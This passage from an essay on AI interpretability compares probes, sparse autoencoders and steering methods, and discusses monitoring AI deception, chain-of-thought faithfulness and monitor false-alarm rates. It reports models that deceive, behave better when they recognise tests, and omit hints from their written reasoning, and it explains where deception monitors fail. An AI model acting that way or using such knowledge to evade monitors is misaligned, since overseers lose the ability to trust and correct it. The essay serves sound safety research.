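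Instead, the linear probe did better on the new prompts. Smith and colleagues measured accuracy by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The probe scored 0.999. A detector using a single feature could not fit the training set, and detectors using around 20 features fitted it but did clearly worse than the probe on the new prompts. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Kantamneni and colleagues, in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), likewise found that sparse autoencoders had no consistent advantage over simple baselines.

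Sparse autoencoders did help in one way, by exposing a flaw in the data. A feature for question marks separated the harmful prompts from the harmless ones, which showed that only the harmless set contained questions. The team corrected the data, and that helped the linear probe too.

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, disputed what the experiment showed. He argued that even a perfect list of a model's concepts might not produce a better detector. He thought the experiment tested whether detectors transfer better when they rely on only a few meaningful concepts, and that the arguments for expecting this were fairly weak. He also denied that a linear probe counts as interpretability when people use it only as a classifier and never examine the direction it has learned. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that harmful intent matters in practice, so a tool that misses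 it has failed at something important. That seems right as a judgement on the tool, but the probe's success is a weak argument for understanding networks from the top down, because a detector can work perfectly while its users understand nothing about the model.

### Steering models

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared many methods on the same tasks. They used 500 concepts and two models from Google's Gemma 2 family to test how well each method could detect a concept in a text and steer the model to include it in its answers. Another AI model marked each steered answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three marks, so it is zero if any of them is zero.

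| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a few added weights | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Reading vector from Zou and colleagues | 0.712 | 0.127 |

Neither approach did well overall. The reading vector did about as badly as the sparse autoencoder, and asking the model to mention the concept steered it better than any other method. The best and simplest detector was the difference between the average activations with the concept present and the average with it absent. This is a top-down method, and Zou and colleagues had found a version of it very effective. They had also found that a pattern can predict behaviour without controlling it, and the linear probes showed the same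 thing, since they were nearly as good at detection but almost useless for steering.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to both lower-scoring methods. Wu and colleagues computed the reading vector from randomly paired activations, although Zou and colleagues had found that it works better when the two examples in a pair differ only in the concept. Bad feature labels lowered the sparse autoencoders' detection score. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to choose the feature for each concept, that score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, though steering did not improve.

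In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) matched features to topic tags that users of the Stack Exchange forums had attached to their posts, and tuned the steering strength for each feature separately. Steering with these features then worked about as well as LoRA had in the original benchmark, but not as well as prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen regard steering as a kind of controlled damage to the model, more useful for checking what a feature does than for running a product.

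### Detecting deception

Reading activations should be most valuable for detecting deception, because prompting doesn't help against a model that is hiding something. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained a probe on a version of Zou and colleagues' contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive. They applied it to Llama 3.3 70B in more realistic situations, such as one where the model conceals insider trading. The probe's AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999, and it caught 95 to 99 percent of deceptive responses when the threshold was set to give false alarms on 1 percent of ordinary chat responses. This is the best result for the top-down approach, since a pattern learned from simple instructions carried over to deception that nobody had asked for. However, the researchers did not yet consider the probe a robust defence.

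In *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by AI agents that use tools, researchers built a probe for falsification with an AUROC of 0.979. At a false alarm rate of 2 percent on innocent turns, the probe caught 56.8 percent of the runs in which the agent falsified something. At 1 percent, it caught only 18.9 percent. An operator who monitored 100,000 innocent turns at the 2 percent setting would get about 2,000 false alarms and still miss over two-fifths of the falsifying runs.

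The two sets of figures are not directly comparable. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues read the activations of the deceiving model itself. The *AgentDecept* probe read the activations of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed a record of what a Gemini agent had done, so the probe could detect only what the record contained.

### Where the approaches meet

In practice the two camps share most of their tools. A feature in a sparse autoencoder is a direction in activation space, like a reading vector, and researchers amplify either one by adding a multiple of it to the activations. Jørgensen and Hansen describe a sparse autoencoder as a set of linear probes without known labels. Sharkey and colleagues count probes, and the work of Zou and colleagues, as mechanistic interpretability. Hendrycks wants that field to shrink, but he co-wrote the Zou paper, which is one of the field's better-known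 papers by their definition.

The methods still differ in whether researchers must know in advance what they are looking for. A probe needs labelled examples, and sometimes nobody can supply the right ones. Marks gives the example of a model whose reports might reflect either its own estimate of what is true or its prediction of what a person would believe. If the two agree on every labelled example, a probe trained on those examples cannot distinguish them. The TruthfulQA results call for caution for the same reason, because a direction that picks out correct answers might track either one.

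Marks thinks features could help here. In one experiment, he and his colleagues had a classifier that guessed people's professions partly from their gender. They found and removed the features related to gender, without needing labelled examples that separated gender from profession. He admits that deleting gendered words from the text also worked well, so the task was easier than it had seemed. He doesn't think interpretability has to be exhaustive to be worth having, and he thinks that if it is ever going to be useful, a vague and approximate version should be useful already.

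Audits are the most direct test of that claim. Amodei describes an exercise in which one team planted a fault in a model and several other teams tried to find it. More than one succeeded, and some of those teams made good use of interpretability tools. But Marks, who worked on the exercise, later noted that searching the training data by meaning, which requires no access to the model's activations, had also worked well.

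Anthropic has since used both approaches on a model it was about to release. Claude Sonnet 4.5 often wrote during safety tests that it was probably being tested, which made its good behaviour in them hard to interpret. According to the model's system card (2025), the safety report published with it, Anthropic's researchers used contrasting prompts and features from sparse autoencoders to look for activation patterns associated with recognizing tests. When they suppressed these patterns, misaligned behaviour increased in some cases. Some of the model's good behaviour had apparently depended on recognizing the tests, and the test results alone could not have shown how much.

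## How far the engineering principle carries over to neural networks

Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 used probes, sparse autoencoders and other tools, all of which analyze a model after training. Plant designers, by contrast, decide before building what the crew will need to see. Researchers disagree about whether AI developers should have to do the same.

### Interpretable by design or explained afterwards

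Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues for making high-stakes decisions with models that are interpretable by design, with a form restricted enough for people to follow the computation itself. She opposes post-hoc explanation, in which a second model imitates an opaque one and is used to explain it. A perfect imitation would make the original unnecessary, and one that agrees with the original 90 percent of the time is wrong in one case out of ten, without the user being able to tell which.

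An imitation can also match every output of a model and still misrepresent how the model produced them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, and because their model depended on race, they accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on race only through race's correlations with age and criminal history.

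For tables of meaningful data, at least, Rudin rejects as a myth the usual defence of opaque models, that they are more accurate. Three if-then rules about age and past crimes predict rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 inputs. If clerks mistype 1 percent of those inputs, roughly 73 percent of the forms will contain an error. In her work on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 percent. Readable models helped her team find mistakes in the data, and correcting those made a significant difference.

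The history of saliency maps supports Rudin's distrust of explanations added later. She shows a photograph for which the maps explaining "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues found that many maps barely depend on a network's weights. They tested this by randomizing a trained network layer by layer, starting from the output. Some methods passed because their maps changed with the weights. The maps from guided backpropagation, a popular method, hardly changed, so they were mostly tracing edges in the image.

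But Rudin's best evidence comes from tabular data, where every column already has a meaning. Nobody has written a short list of rules that can hold a conversation. People who accept post-hoc explanation mostly argue from this limitation. The most capable models are opaque and companies deploy them anyway, so they consider an imperfect look inside better than none. Hendrycks adds that interpretable models might have to choose only actions they can clearly explain, which is a reason to expect them to perform worse.

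### The cost of an interpretable language model

Researchers have trained language models that are interpretable by design. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each unit had few connections to trace. For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers then removed the parts of the model that the task didn't need. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well.

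One of these circuits determines whether a list of lists needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages that signal over all the text so far and compares the average with a threshold. That average shrinks as the text gets longer, so the researchers expected the model to fail on a very long list. It did, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This is a very small example of what Hendrycks and Mazeika hoped for in 2022, because the researchers used their knowledge of the mechanism to predict a failure before they had seen it.

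However, these models take 100 to 1,000 times more computation to train and run than ordinary models of comparable ability. Gao and colleagues think these models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 survey of the field, still describes it as difficult to keep such models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

The company Guide Labs found a much cheaper method that explains much less. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe Steerling-8B, a model with about 8 billion weights. (Adebayo, who led the saliency test, is one of the authors.) They drew up a list of more than 33,000 concepts, labelled over a trillion fragments of text with them, and built the model so that its score for each possible next word is a sum:

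score = contribution of concept 1 + contribution of concept 2 + … + remainder

If "Mediterranean cuisine" contributes 1.5 to the score for "olive", removing that concept lowers the score by exactly 1.5. The explanation is therefore part of the computation and cannot diverge from it.

Steerling-8B comes within about 10 percent of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models that were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. In experiments over a thousandfold range of computation, the concept layer reduced performance by a small, constant amount.

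But the sum covers only the last step. An ordinary network still determines how active each concept is, and Madsen and colleagues do not claim that people can understand the whole model. Labels can also be incomplete. For example, a concept labeled "sports" might carry hidden information about gender, and the sum would still be correct. So partial interpretability is now fairly practical for language models, but anything close to full interpretability remains far from practical for the most capable ones.

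### Understanding the guard instead of the model

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) uses aviation to explain why testing a finished system is not enough without understanding its design. Catastrophic failures of an airliner's critical systems must be rarer than about one in a billion hours. If a system has run for some number of hours without failing, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will run for as long again is only about even. Testing alone would therefore take around a billion hours, or 115,000 years. Even with a thousand copies running at once, it would take more than a century.

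Engineers get around this by examining the design. If the examination makes them 95 percent confident that the system has no faults, a failure-free test supports a prediction about ten times as long as the test itself. A manufacturer that expects 100,000 hours of use in the first year then needs only 10,000 hours of testing. After that, it can rely on the system's record in service.

Bloomfield and Rushby consider that kind of understanding infeasible for neural networks, so they don't take this as an argument for interpretable AI. They would leave the network opaque and guard it with simpler systems that engineers understand. For instance, a network might drive a car that also has a conventional emergency brake with its own radar. They don't mind how a model produced an output, such as a schedule or a piece of software, if an independent tool can check it.

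Using a guard is a sensible reading of the transparency principle, because the operator then has to understand only the guard. It helps less with a general-purpose language model, because engineers have to know the hazards to design a guard, and the model's hazards depend on everything people might use it for. There is also no sensor that detects deception the way radar detects objects. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that many guards would themselves need AI to perceive what is going on, and then somebody has to decide how far to trust the guard.

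### Written reasoning compared with the command light

The nearest equivalent in AI to the command light at Three Mile Island is the chain of thought, the text a reasoning model produces before its answer. Anyone can read it, and many people treat it as a view of the model's workings. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025), which argues against this, found that 16 of 42 medical AI papers presented chain of thought as a way to make models interpretable.

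To test written reasoning, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint pointing to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint evidently made the difference, so they check whether the reasoning mentions it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) applied this test to 12 open-weight models with 498 questions, which produced 10,276 switched answers. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as judge, found that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 percent of them. A second method, keyword matching backed up by three other AI judges, gave 82.6 percent.

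| Model | Acknowledged the hint, by Claude Sonnet 4 (%) | By keywords and three judges (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9 | 97.6 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81.0 | 71.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8 | 94.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3 | 98.9 |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7 | 37.1 |

The choice of judge matters a great deal, since Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the twelve by one method and seventh by the other. The wording of the hints probably matters too. In an earlier test with less explicit hints, Chen and colleagues found a rate of only 39 percent for DeepSeek-R1. The kind of hint also made a difference in Young's results. Models acknowledged the hint 79.4 percent of the time when it was a supposedly stolen answer key, but only 35.5 percent of the time when it was a claim that they had given the same answer before.

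Users who see only the final answer learn much less. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 10,506 such cases, also from 12 open-weight models. The answer mentioned the hint in only about a third of them. In 55.4 percent, the hint appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer, and in 11.8 percent it appeared in neither.

Several researchers think these tests use the wrong standard. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that leaving out a hint is not the same as reasoning unfaithfully, since no step-by-step narrative can contain everything a network computes. The evaluation organization METR takes a more practical view in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). It treats written reasoning as a scratchpad that a model needs for long or complicated work, and asks only whether the reasoning contains enough information for developers to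 monitor the model.

Decent evidence supports the scratchpad view. In *LLM CoTs remain monitorable*, Dhoot tested 11 models and found that they often used simple hints without mentioning them. When a hint required computation to decode, unmentioned use fell to nearly the baseline rate. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues had an AI rater judge whether a person could follow the reasoning and whether it contained everything needed to reach the answer. Several leading models scored high on difficult problems, though the method does not test models that are trying to evade a monitor. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) found fairly low rates of unfaithful reasoning on ordinary prompts without planted hints.

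So written reasoning is a better instrument than the command light, and more like the pressurizer gauge, which was accurate but showed only one part of the plant. In 2026 Anthropic called Claude Opus 4.8's written reasoning "a good reflection of its subsequent behavior". But it reported that in a later model, Claude Mythos 5, awareness of being tested and reasoning about being graded were significant and "not always verbalized".

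### State variables that nobody chose

*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies Leveson's idea of a process model to AI and adds that a person who supervises an AI system also needs a model of how the AI behaves. But building a process model requires knowing which variables matter.

Engineers at a power plant can list the quantities worth measuring. Three Mile Island had no gauge for the water level around the core, but any engineer there could have named it as something to measure. Nobody can write such a list for a large neural network. Researchers have to discover which quantities are meaningful, and their tools give different answers. Madsen and colleagues point out that sparse autoencoders trained from different random seeds learn different features.

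Guide Labs avoids this problem by choosing the variables in advance, as plant designers do. But the list then contains only concepts that somebody thought of, or at least that appear in labelled text. A fault missing from the list ends up in the remainder, so this method cannot replace the brain scan that Amodei wants.

The variables may be easier to discover than they seem in ordinary networks. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the surviving weights in sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models. This suggests that ordinary networks are hard to interpret partly because of how developers train them. Still, Gao and colleagues found that on harder tasks even their sparse models spread a concept over several units that also had other functions. They accept that more capable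 models may do complex things in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

With a dependable probe, an operator worried only about deception could do without the full list. But a probe cannot assure the operator that no other dangerous variable is missing from the panel.

### Information that people can use

Even a correct and complete display helps only if people respond to it properly. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had people estimate the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. The predictions were the same for everyone, but only some people could see how the model calculated them. People who saw the workings of a model with only a few inputs were better at forecasting its predictions, so the explanation succeeded by Hendrycks's standard of predictive power. But when the model made a large mistake,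 people who could see its workings were worse at noticing and correcting it, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

These were lay people recruited online, whereas Rudin's grid engineers knew their data and could fix it. Interpretability may well help experts find faults in a model even if it doesn't help users catch a bad answer. But experts can still make mistakes. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the crash of a British Midland Boeing 737 at Kegworth in 1989, which killed 47 people. A fan blade broke in the left engine and smoke filled the cabin. In the earlier 737s that the pilots knew, cabin air came from the right engine, so they shut down the right engine, although several instruments correctly indicated a fault in the left. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that an AI co-pilot would have to diagnose both the fault and the pilots' mistaken belief, then direct their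 attention to the instruments that contradict that belief.

Rare events make a monitor's output harder still to use. Suppose a monitor catches 95 percent of deceptive answers and gives false alarms on 1 percent of honest ones, which is about as good as the best probe so far. A model gives a million answers, of which 100 are deceptive:

real alarms = 0.95 × 100 = 95

false alarms = 0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999

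share of alarms that are real = 95 / 10,094 ≈ 0.9 percent

A reviewer who spent five minutes on each alarm would need about 840 hours, or 21 working weeks, to find the 95 deceptive answers, and about 99 of every 100 alarms would be false. The operators at Three Mile Island may have had better odds than that when they stopped noticing alarms, but the reviewer would be similarly tempted to ignore them. For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500.

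The monitor is still useful as a filter, since it cuts a million answers to about ten thousand and misses only five of the deceptive ones. A second monitor with the same error rates could check the alarms. If its errors were independent of the first monitor's, it would flag about 90 deceptive answers and 100 honest ones, so nearly half of the remaining alarms would be real. But two probes that read the same activations would probably make many of the same mistakes. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest pairing a network with a very different, rule-based system. They find it plausible that the two would fail independently, but admit that this lacks experimental confirmation.

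### Hendrycks's own cautions

Unlike a valve, a model under training pressure may behave differently when it is being watched. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* warns that the ability to monitor a model's written reasoning may be fragile under different training procedures.

Hendrycks himself warns in the textbook that people working on AI safety "should not anchor to individual safety approaches" from rockets or power plants, because hazardous technologies differ too much for a method to transfer directly. He prefers to draw on general knowledge about complex systems of people and machines. His warning is a good reason not to copy a control room's alarm panel, but it is a weaker objection to the transparency principle, which defines what operators need and leaves the method open.

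His other, more damaging caution is that high reliability organizations usually have near-complete knowledge of their technical processes, which have stayed much the same for decades, so people could learn from errors and refine their safety systems. Operators of a new technology have neither advantage. AI developers now replace their leading models within months, and two networks that perform equally well can work differently inside, so some of what people learn about one model may not hold for its successor.
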